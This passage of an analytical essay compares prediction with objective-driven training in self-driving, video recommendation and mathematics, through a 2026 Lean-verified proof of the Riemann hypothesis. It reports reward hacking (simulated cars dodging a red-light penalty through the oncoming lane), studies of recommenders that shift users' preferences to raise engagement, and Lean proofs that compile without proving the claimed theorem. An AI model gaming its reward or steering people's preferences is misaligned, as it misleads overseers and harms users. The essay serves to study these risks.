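where H is the effective length of the task, S the number of possible situations and N the number of recorded steps. More data shrinks the second term but not the first. If C is 1.01 and H is 100, the limit never falls below 0.5. The corresponding limit for offline reinforcement learning is roughly √(CSH/N) + CSH/N, which goes to zero as the data grow.

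These are worst-case limits, so they don't prove that copying will do worse on a particular task. In experiments with mazes, robot arms and Atari games, Kumar and colleagues found that offline reinforcement learning could beat copying even with expert data, but only after careful tuning. Earlier comparisons by other researchers had mixed results.

Driving seems to have the right structure, since crashes are rare and most moments are uneventful. But C is finite only if the recordings include the actions that the best policy would take. Careful drivers provide few examples of escaping from a skid, and rewards can't make up for the missing examples, so someone has to collect or simulate them.

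### Learning without human drivers

A fast enough simulator can replace the recordings altogether. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy at Apple in simulated towns with up to 150 road users, all controlled by the same network. Like AlphaGo Zero, the policy learned without human examples. It drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

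Driving has no winner, so the researchers had to define a reward. It covered reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, staying in the lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and avoiding harsh acceleration. They varied the weights between cars, so that some drove cautiously and others ran red lights. Each car had access to its own weights but not the others', and had to learn to cope with unpredictable drivers.

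The policy beat the best specialised systems on three standard tests, two of which use scenes recorded on real roads. In one test it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged five to be both avoidable and its own fault. When they set every simulated car to prioritise safety, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. This figure isn't comparable with the average for drivers in the United States, about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police, because the simulated cars shared the road with others driven by the same policy and were given the positions of nearby vehicles instead of having to recognise them from camera images.

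Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a method similar to Apple's on a map of Tartu in Estonia. On one set of test routes, their policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for the Apple policy. Their networks were a tenth of the size, were trained much less and were never trained on the test's maps, so this isn't a strict replication.

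Sisask and colleagues also found a clear case of reward hacking. Their simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane, with a penalty for crossing it. Some cars avoided the penalty by driving around the end of the line, in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined. Most of the others occurred because the training simulator and the test defined a violation differently.

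A policy can also satisfy its reward exactly and still drive badly around other drivers. Drivers have to coordinate with each other, unlike chess players, for whom a strange move that wins is a good move. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that cars trained only with each other may settle on conventions that people don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the same concern and uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play.

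Cornelisse and colleagues found that a driving policy trained by self-play can need very little human data. Their reward was only +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They trained a small network to copy 30 minutes of human driving, then penalised the self-play policy for departing from that network's predictions. Tested among replayed human traffic, the policy caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for self-play without human data and 1.6% for an imitation system trained on 52 days of driving. With only 30 minutes of data, the imitation system caused a collision in 12.5% of scenes. The policy learns from the reward to arrive safely and from the recordings to do so in the way other drivers expect.

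### What deployed cars use

By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the system in more detail. It combines most of the methods above:

- Prediction: a large model combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), and predicts what other road users will do.
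- Planning: the same model generates possible paths for the car.
- Imitation: Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers. Now an automated critic finds poor driving by the fleet, and Waymo generates better versions for the model to learn from. Smaller models that fit in the car learn by copying larger ones.
- Reinforcement learning: the model practises in a simulator, with rewards and penalties for its actions.
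- Checking: a separate system in the car tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

Waymo considers replayed recordings insufficient for testing and training because the recorded traffic doesn't respond to the car, so it uses simulated traffic that does. Prediction and generation therefore also create the simulated world in which the driving policy practises, and engineers can change a scene with a written instruction (Waymo, 2026). The company doesn't say how much of the cars' performance comes from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning, but it reports that they have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers.

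Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla, like Waymo, controls its cars with a model trained end to end. Training adjusts all parts of such a model together, from sensor input to driving decisions. An end-to-end model can learn by imitation, from rewards or from both, so we can't infer from this description which method either company uses.

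### How much of an objective driving needs

These results suggest that a safety reward gives better results in dangerous situations, and does so with far less human data, but they don't show that a car must have an objective. In the comparison by Cornelisse and colleagues, the imitation system caused collisions in 25% of scenes when trained on ten minutes of data, 6.9% with three hours, 3.3% with 30 hours and 1.6% with 52 days. More recordings were still reducing collisions at the end of that range.

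The need for a closed loop is better established. DAgger, synthetic mistakes, closed-loop imitation and reinforcement learning all train the policy on situations its own errors could lead to, unlike plain copying of recordings.

When developers do use an objective, it can be very narrow. Lu and colleagues rewarded only distance from other vehicles and the road's edge. They discounted rewards by a factor of 0.92 per step, so a collision 50 steps ahead counted for less than 2% of an immediate one. The Apple policy looks further ahead and reroutes if its road is blocked, but its reward concerns only the trip. A passenger chooses the destination and a route planner can choose the roads, so the policy needs no goals that extend beyond the trip.

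It needs little general knowledge either. The Apple network has six million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model, and has learned only how traffic moves. Real streets are less predictable, so Waymo adds a model trained with Google's Gemini to interpret rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane or a police officer directing traffic by hand. That model is too slow to control the car, so it sends a description of the scene to faster parts of the system, which determine how the car drives.

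## Content recommendation: predicting clicks compared with optimising long-term use

Users return to a video platform, so its developers have to decide how much of a user's later behaviour to credit to each recommendation. A driving policy's reward, by contrast, can end when the passenger gets out.

### From film ratings to clicks

In the Netflix Prize, a competition that ended in 2009, recommendation was a pure prediction task. Netflix released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,189 users had given to 17,770 films. These covered about 1.2% of the possible user-film pairs. Teams had to predict other ratings that users had already given but Netflix had held back, so their predictions could not change those ratings. The winners received $1 million for beating Netflix's own algorithm by 10.06%.

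*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes the usual way to rank content, such as videos, by predicted clicks. The system records what it showed and how users responded, trains a model to predict the response to each item, and displays the items with the highest scores. The model only predicts, but choosing what to display affects the outcome, because users can only click on videos they are shown. Such a system is therefore goal-directed in a minimal sense, since it selects videos for their effect on the user, but it considers only the immediate effect.

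The choice of effect also changes the ranking. Suppose a sensational clip has a 20% chance of a click and holds viewers who click for one minute, while a documentary has a 5% chance and holds them for 12. The clip ranks first by clicks, but the documentary ranks first by expected watch time, with 0.6 minutes against 0.2.

To count later behaviour as well, developers can change what the model predicts. In the method of *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, called SlateQ, the training target for a video that the user clicked is

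r + d × Σ pᵢQᵢ

where r is the immediate engagement, pᵢ is the chance that the user picks video i on the next visit, Qᵢ is that video's own estimated long-term value, and d is a discount that shrinks as the gap between visits grows. Suppose d is 0.8, video A brings 10 minutes now and an expected 5 later, and video B brings 8 now and 12 later. A short-term ranker prefers A. With later visits included, A scores 14 and B scores 17.6.

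The model still learns by fitting numbers to past data, but the ranking now favours videos that lead to more use later. Video B gets the same score whether it satisfied the user, introduced a long series, or made the user easier to please with low-quality videos.

### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender trained with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The recommender is one of many programs that nominate videos, which a separate model then ranks for display. Each action is choosing a video from a catalogue of millions. The immediate reward reflects what the user does with the video, and is zero if the user doesn't click. Training credits each recommendation with the rewards of the following 4 to 10 hours.

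AlphaGo could learn from games against itself, but Google couldn't simulate YouTube's users realistically, so the recommender had to learn mostly from skewed records of what earlier systems had shown. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten items whose rewards run from 1 to 10. The old system shows the worst item most often (10 times in 55) and the best item least often (once in 55). Without a correction, the new policy learns to choose each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. It therefore picks the best item (10 × 1) and the worst (1 × 10) equally often, about 4.5% of the time each, and favours the items in the middle.

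The correction multiplies each recorded example by

π(a|s) / β(a|s)

where π is the probability that the new policy recommends video a to a user in state s, and β is an estimate of the same probability for the earlier systems. Examples that the earlier systems rarely produced then count for more, and in the ten-item case the new policy learns to choose the best item every time. A few rare examples could dominate training, so Chen and colleagues capped this ratio at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148 in a live test, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

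A second correction allows for the fact that YouTube shows several videos at once. If the system draws K videos, one with probability π appears with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. Training therefore multiplies each update by

K(1 − π)^(K−1)

With K = 16, this multiplier is close to 16 for a video that the policy almost never picks. When π reaches 20%, the video appears in 97% of sets and the multiplier drops to about 0.6. Training then largely stops raising the video's probability, which leaves room for other videos the user might like.

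In live tests, the first correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos outside the most frequently nominated ones. Users watched 0.53% more videos, but viewing time didn't change significantly. Chen and colleagues took the extra videos as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more, but people may also click on more videos when fewer of them hold their attention. The second correction increased viewing time by 0.85%. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes, each version became the control for the next, so these effects can't simply be added up.

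Both sides of each test also used the same reward, so the results show the value of correcting the data but don't measure the value of counting several hours of later behaviour. The SlateQ experiment on YouTube is better evidence about the longer horizon. For three weeks, some users received rankings based on estimated long-term engagement, while a control group received rankings from YouTube's existing model, which used immediate engagement. The two models had the same network structure and inputs. Users in the first group spent significantly more time per session, so the longer horizon improved the measure YouTube cared about.

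### Generative recommenders in 2025 and 2026

Several large platforms now generate recommendations much as a language model generates words. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that gives each video a three-part code, from coarse to fine, and recommends videos by generating their codes. Its training combines prediction of users' behaviour with reinforcement learning. The system handled about a quarter of requests on Kuaishou's two apps, increased time spent in them by 0.54% and 1.24%, and cost about a tenth as much to run as a traditional pipeline. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

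Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning don't necessarily optimise for long-term use. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) bases its reward on how long a user plays each video, compared with videos of similar length in that user's history. Rewards from real feedback avoid the errors of a learned reward model, and the report says they can avoid reward hacking, but playing time is still only a proxy for what users value. According to *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), some recommenders built on language models use reinforcement learning mostly to predict the next interaction, not to increase long-term reward. *PLUM* (2025) describes a generative model launched at YouTube whose training consists of further pre-training and supervised fine-tuning.

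Live tests suggest that the choice of model can matter more than the final stage of training. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that a generative recommender on the Chinese wholesale site 1688 generated 25.3% more sales by value than a traditional one over 15 days. The paper's extra training stage, in which the model learns from several teacher models, accounted for only a 3.4% gain over the site's existing generative recommender, so that recommender must already have been about 21% ahead of the traditional one.

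The retailer JD tested a supervised model and a version with reinforcement learning on its homepage. *GenRec* (2026) reports that both significantly increased clicks and purchases, and JD fully deployed the version with reinforcement learning. But improving a learned reward score doesn't always improve results with users. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), one method improved some reward scores in offline tests but had no significant effect on the main engagement measures in a two-week live test. A modified method, which updated only on examples where the reward model seemed reliable, increased time spent by 0.23% in a later test.

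Long-term use can also improve without a long-term reward. In Brazil, the video app Kwai tested a recommender with added components for watch time, sharing and new videos. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that the number of users still active after seven days rose by 0.19%, although none of these components targeted retention.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it changes the outcome it predicts. Self-fulfilling medical forecasts are one example, and recommendations are another, because people watch what a platform promotes.

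Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses watch time as an example. Suppose that a video's quality earns it 6 minutes per visitor, and that the platform gives more prominence to videos with higher predictions, which adds 0.4 minutes for every minute predicted:

actual watch time = 6 + 0.4 × predicted watch time

If the first model predicts 5 minutes, visitors watch for 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 minutes. After retraining on this result, the model predicts 8, and visitors watch for 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. Each round cuts the error by 60%, and the predictions settle at 10, because 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. The model is then exactly right, but its prediction causes four of the ten minutes.

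Perdomo and colleagues call such a point *performatively stable*. They prove that retraining reaches one if the model's influence on the data is small enough and the error measure has a suitable shape. Each round of retraining only fits the model to the data that the previous round produced, so no round optimises for changing viewers.

A learner that chose its predictions for their consequences would behave differently, as a coin example from the same paper illustrates. Suppose the chance of heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because it makes the chance of heads exactly 75%, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83% raises the chance of heads only to about 77%, but its expected squared error is lower, about 0.183, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. An exaggerated forecast scores best here,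 whereas a weather model gains nothing by exaggerating a storm.

Some researchers worry that repeated retraining will amplify a model's influence without limit. In the watch-time example, this would happen if each predicted minute added 1.5 minutes instead of 0.4. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can prevent it. With a strong enough penalty, the predictions settle at values proportional to the videos' quality, so the ranking is still correct.

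That result assumes that promotion affects all videos equally. Suppose a second video earns 7 minutes on quality but gains only 0.2 minutes for each minute predicted. Its predictions settle at 8.75 minutes, below the first video's 10, even though it is the better video. Under Hardt's more general equations, which allow for such differences, retraining can settle on a ranking that is not the best one.

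### Learners that change their own data

A recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which training methods lead a learner to make its users more predictable.

In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes less variable on the next step and so easier to predict. Learners given ordinary training did not exploit this and kept both predictions near zero. The researchers then kept the same error measure but added population-based training, which runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had made their later numbers easier to predict tended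 to score well and be copied, so many runs ended with predictions above 0.5 for the second number.

The second test rewards an agent for cooperating with its future self. By cooperating, the agent loses half a point now and gains one point on the next step. Its training counted only the current reward (γ = 0), so it should never have cooperated. Agents given simple training passed this test too, but agents selected by population-based training often cooperated. Q-learning, another standard method, failed even without such selection. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that tends to repeat its actions will often be cooperating when the reward for its previous cooperation arrives, and can wrongly attribute that reward to its current action.

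Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. They programmed users to become more interested in the topics they were shown and less likely to return if they disliked the top article, so some change in users was expected. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests shift faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, those trained this way produced larger shifts only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit the effect.

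Choosing between versions of a product by their results over some weeks is a similar kind of selection, and Branwen suspects Google does this with Maps. A click predictor could therefore come to favour content that increases later use even if nobody trained it to, though Krueger and colleagues didn't test this on a real platform.

### Simulated shifts in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared short and long horizons directly in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their simulated users gradually adopted preferences that suited what they expected the system to offer. Users with some preferences also chose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

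The table shows total engagement per user. It also shows how much the same choices would have been worth under the preferences the user started with, and under those the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under preferences after random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
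| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easy to satisfy. Their eventual choices had a slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. The short-horizon recommender moved users less far in the same direction. The penalised versions included the other two values in their objective. For the long-horizon recommender, this prevented most of the harmful shift but reduced engagement by 30%.

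Carroll and colleagues want platforms to estimate such shifts before they deploy a recommender, using a model of users learned from past data. In their simulation, the penalised recommender scored better than the unpenalised one on both the learned model's estimates and the true values, but the estimates understated the harm from the unpenalised one.

The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that this may not happen in real settings. Random recommendations are also a crude stand-in for how people's tastes would develop without a recommender.

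### Evidence about real users

Online content influences people. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changes to what people saw affected their behaviour, mood, beliefs or preferences, and Krueger and colleagues cite a finding that people rate a fake news story as more accurate if they have seen it before. A more specific claim is that recommenders trained on long-term reward learn to exploit this influence, but in 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had yet to be measured.

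The platforms' live tests measure viewing time, purchases and return visits. All of these could rise because a service got better or because its users became easier to satisfy, and the tests can't show which happened. For example, *AIGQ* (2026) reports that Taobao's system for suggesting searches increased seven-day retention by 3.73% in a month-long test, but this figure doesn't show why people returned.

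Some results count against the idea that optimising for a reward must narrow what people see. YouTube's first correction spread nominations across more videos, and JD's recommender increased the exposure of rarely seen products by 10%. Almost 40% of the detailed product categories in Taobao's suggestions came from none of its other recommendation sources. However, a recommender can show more variety and still shift users' preferences, so these results are weaker evidence against manipulation.

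### Shortening the horizon

If a recommender's reward covers only the user's response to the current recommendation, changing the user's future preferences can't increase it. Setting the discount factor γ to zero limits the reward in this way, because it removes all later rewards from the total. The recommender then has no incentive to change users' preferences, but it can still change them by accident, as the short-horizon recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation did.

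Selecting between versions of a system can also bring back the incentive to change its environment, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. They tried to prevent this by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of changing one copy went to the next learner. This worked well in the two simple tests but not on the simulated news site. Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding such incentives by building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals.

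A short horizon can also reduce engagement and the quality of recommendations. In the SlateQ simulations, random recommendations produced an average of 159.2 units of engagement per session, a short-horizon recommender 166.3 and the best long-horizon one 174.6. The short-horizon recommender therefore achieved less than half of the best one's improvement over random choice. It also recommended worse videos, because good videos in this simulation kept people watching for longer, and only the long-horizon recommenders took that into account.

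Users' interests could shift in this simulation too, and a recommender could gain by steering them towards topics with better videos. A long horizon can therefore give a platform an incentive to improve its users' choices as well as to make them easier to satisfy, and removing the long horizon removes both incentives. YouTube compromises with a window of 4 to 10 hours, which is long enough to credit a video with keeping someone watching for the rest of the evening, but too short to credit it with creating a taste that increases viewing a month later.

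## Mathematics: text prediction compared with training on correct answers

Unlike a recommender's results, the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on how people react to it, so developers can score a mathematical text without waiting to see what effect it has. Researchers can also test fairly directly what an objective adds by training a copy of a base model on checked answers and giving both versions the same problems.

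### Why a likely answer can be wrong

A base model continues a problem with the kind of text that usually follows such problems, which could be a correct solution, a common mistake or the next exercise in the book. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. If most of the answers in the training data say 10 cents, a model that always gives its most probable answer will be wrong every time. The same thing happens to a low-temperature chess network when most players make the same blunder.

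Base models also fail for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a recent base model, says such models often make formatting errors and that their results vary substantially between attempts. Worked examples in the prompt can help, and longer ones generally raise scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. But on harder problems, examples can restrict how long the model reasons, so the developers leave them out and let the model make many independent attempts.

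### Generating many attempts and checking them

Wrong attempts do little harm if a verifier can reject them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table compares a success rate of 1% with one of one in a million.

| Attempts | Chance of a success, p = 1% | Chance of a success, p = one in a million |
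| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

If a model's success rate is 1% per attempt, a developer needs 459 attempts for a 99% chance of at least one success, which is often practical. If the rate is one in a million, the developer needs about 4.6 million attempts for the same chance. At 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, that is 46 billion tokens for one problem.

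For such problems, the search needs direction. Suppose a proof has six steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It gets all six right once in a million attempts on average. If the verifier can check each step separately, the model needs an average of ten attempts per step, or 60 in total. But this works only if a person or the model has already divided the proof into the right steps.

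It also requires a verifier that can check the steps. Answers to the AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can check them against a list. But a random guess is right one time in a thousand, and 1,024 random guesses include the right answer 64% of the time. A *formal proof* avoids this problem. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines it as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, generally by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic.

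### Training on checked answers

Filtering doesn't change the model, so the next hard problem takes just as many attempts. Reinforcement learning uses the same checks to train the model to produce correct attempts more often. An influential early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek started from a base model and gave it problems with known answers, without first training it on worked solutions. A program rewarded the model for correct final answers and for separating its reasoning from its answer.

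For each problem, the model produced a group of attempts. Training then made each attempt more or less probable according to

(r − m) / s

where r is that attempt's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0, the correct ones get a value of +1.73 and the others −0.58.

DeepSeek reported that the model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions also became much longer and included more checking of earlier steps, although training did not explicitly reward either. But the solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, presumably because a muddled solution with the right answer received the same reward as a clear one. DeepSeek added further stages of training, including worked examples, to make the solutions from its main model,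 R1, easier to read.

The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of the eight succeeds 7.7% of the time, but if the chance is one in a million, almost none ever do. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this difficulty, because every game it played against itself had a winner.

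### Whether the training adds new abilities

This training is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it teaches a model to solve problems that its base model can't. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained on checked answers, and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right.

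The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In one of the researchers' own training runs, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

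A made-up example with two problems shows how both can happen. The base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, the model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Training has raised average accuracy on one attempt from 10.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, though, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, whereas the trained model solves only A.

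Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the models' solutions to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered correctly. On the AIME, the figure was five out of six, excluding one ambiguous case.

They also found that a model could learn new abilities by copying. A model trained on solutions from a stronger reasoning model solved more problems than its base model, even when both had many attempts. Like the chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations, it learned through prediction what another system had found by pursuing an objective.

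Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got much of the benefit of training on correct answers without further training. They changed how they sampled text from the model, favouring whole solutions to which it assigned high probability. Lowering the temperature instead favours probable words one at a time. Suppose 40% of a model's solutions start with algebra and continue identically, while 60% start with a guess and split equally between three endings. Squaring the probabilities of the first step gives 0.16 for algebra and 0.36 for guessing, so the model guesses even more often. Squaring the probabilities of whole solutions gives 0.16 for algebra and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for guessing, so algebra becomes more common.

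Doing this exactly would require listing every possible solution, which no program can do. Karan and Du's method instead writes part of a solution, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version, based largely on the probability the model assigns to each. It repeats this many times as the solution grows. The table shows the results for one small model on MATH-500.

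| Method | Correct on a single answer |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 49.6% |
| Base model at a low temperature | 69.0% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% |

The sampling method uses no verifier, but it still optimises at run time, with the model's own probabilities as the score. Maximising that score didn't give the best results, which is consistent with the bat-and-ball example. The method also generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary use of the model. For problems like these, training on correct answers seems less like a requirement than a way to do the extra computation once instead of repeating it for every problem, as sampling does. However, the base model already solved half of these problems, so the result provides little evidence about research mathematics.

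Studies from 2026 report that training on correct answers can enable a model to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, including some from a benchmark that the training hadn't used. The total number of solvable problems could still fall because the model lost the ability to solve others, which the paper attributes to overtraining. The falling totals that Yue and colleagues found therefore don't show that the model learned nothing new.

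A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256. Some of the apparently new abilities may therefore be ones the model already had but very rarely showed.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests why this distinction may matter little in practice. The chance of completing a long argument shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so a modest improvement at each step can greatly increase it. In the six-step example, raising the success rate per step from 10% to 50% increases the chance of a complete proof from one in a million to 1.6%. With 256 attempts, the chance of at least one complete proof goes from 0.03% to 98%, even though the model could already do every step.

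Developers may still want to keep the base model's rare successes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that a single reward for correct answers mixes up three operations: preserving rare solutions, making reliable ones more likely and discovering new ones. Ordinary training mainly makes reliable solutions more likely. The paper's method gained most of its advantage by retaining the ability to solve problems that the base model could sometimes solve.

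### The Riemann hypothesis

By 2026, AI systems were solving research problems far harder than any in these experiments. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single vertical line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed.

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic described an attempt by an unreleased version of its language model Claude to prove the hypothesis. A staff member who wasn't a mathematician asked Claude to try and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, while the staff member mostly sent encouragement. The copies ran 2,400 commands, made thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work.

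Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%, though it didn't prove the hypothesis itself. The work used 31 million tokens, enough for only 3,100 separate attempts of 10,000 tokens each. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of finding a solution, that many attempts would find one about 0.3% of the time. Claude did much better by using the results of earlier work to decide what to try next.

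On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge thought of combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, the proof links many copies of one construction, and Claude proposed how many to use. Alpöge expected that number to astonish other mathematicians.

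In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI couldn't have found the proof without this guidance. A similar request without expert guidance failed in August, which is consistent with his argument, but Anthropic may have used a different model by November. Expert guidance isn't always necessary for new mathematics. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that most of the several hundred results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

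Neither of Claude's results shows how much reinforcement learning contributed. Anthropic's account of the August attempt describes the prompts and tools but not how the company trained the model.

### What the proof checkers guaranteed

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Lean checks each step, but a program that compiles doesn't necessarily prove what its author claims. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, though it would reject any proof of it.

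A proof can also be correct but establish something other than the paper's main theorem. Buzzard notes that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. A Lean file can also contain gaps. Abramov (2025) shows in *The Math Is Haunted* that the placeholder "sorry" makes Lean treat any goal as finished without proving it.

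Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof the day after its release, on four grounds:

- The formal statement is correct. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts have vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
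- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

People wrote the formal statement before the proof existed (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025), so Claude couldn't have made the problem easier by changing it. Using several checkers protects against a bug in any one of them, and Lean had needed a fix for such a bug a few months earlier. Rubinstein also found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out hidden assumptions and leftover placeholders (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

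Checking the proof took far less work than finding it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. This difference makes it practical to filter or train on proofs, because a verifier may have to reject a huge number of attempts for each one it accepts.

But a checker doesn't measure whether anyone can understand a proof. Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein's explanation for human readers, written with the help of AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 unproved hypotheses. A developer who wants short or clear proofs has to make the objective reward brevity or clarity, and clarity is much harder to check than length.

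### An objective that scores only text

A reward for correct answers is an objective over the text the model produces. Two identical proofs earn the same reward, even if only one makes its author famous. A model can therefore earn the maximum reward without any preference about the wider world.

The trained model could still have such a preference. The agent that learned to run to the end of the level instead of towards the coin also had a correct reward.

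Commentators disagree about what the Riemann proof implies for other tasks. Yudkowsky (quoted by Mowshowitz) expects the methods behind it to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that AI research may soon speed up, but thinks it is lucky for safety that superhuman research came before broad autonomy in the real world. He considers this order a coincidence, because the companies are training for autonomy too. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says the skills might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

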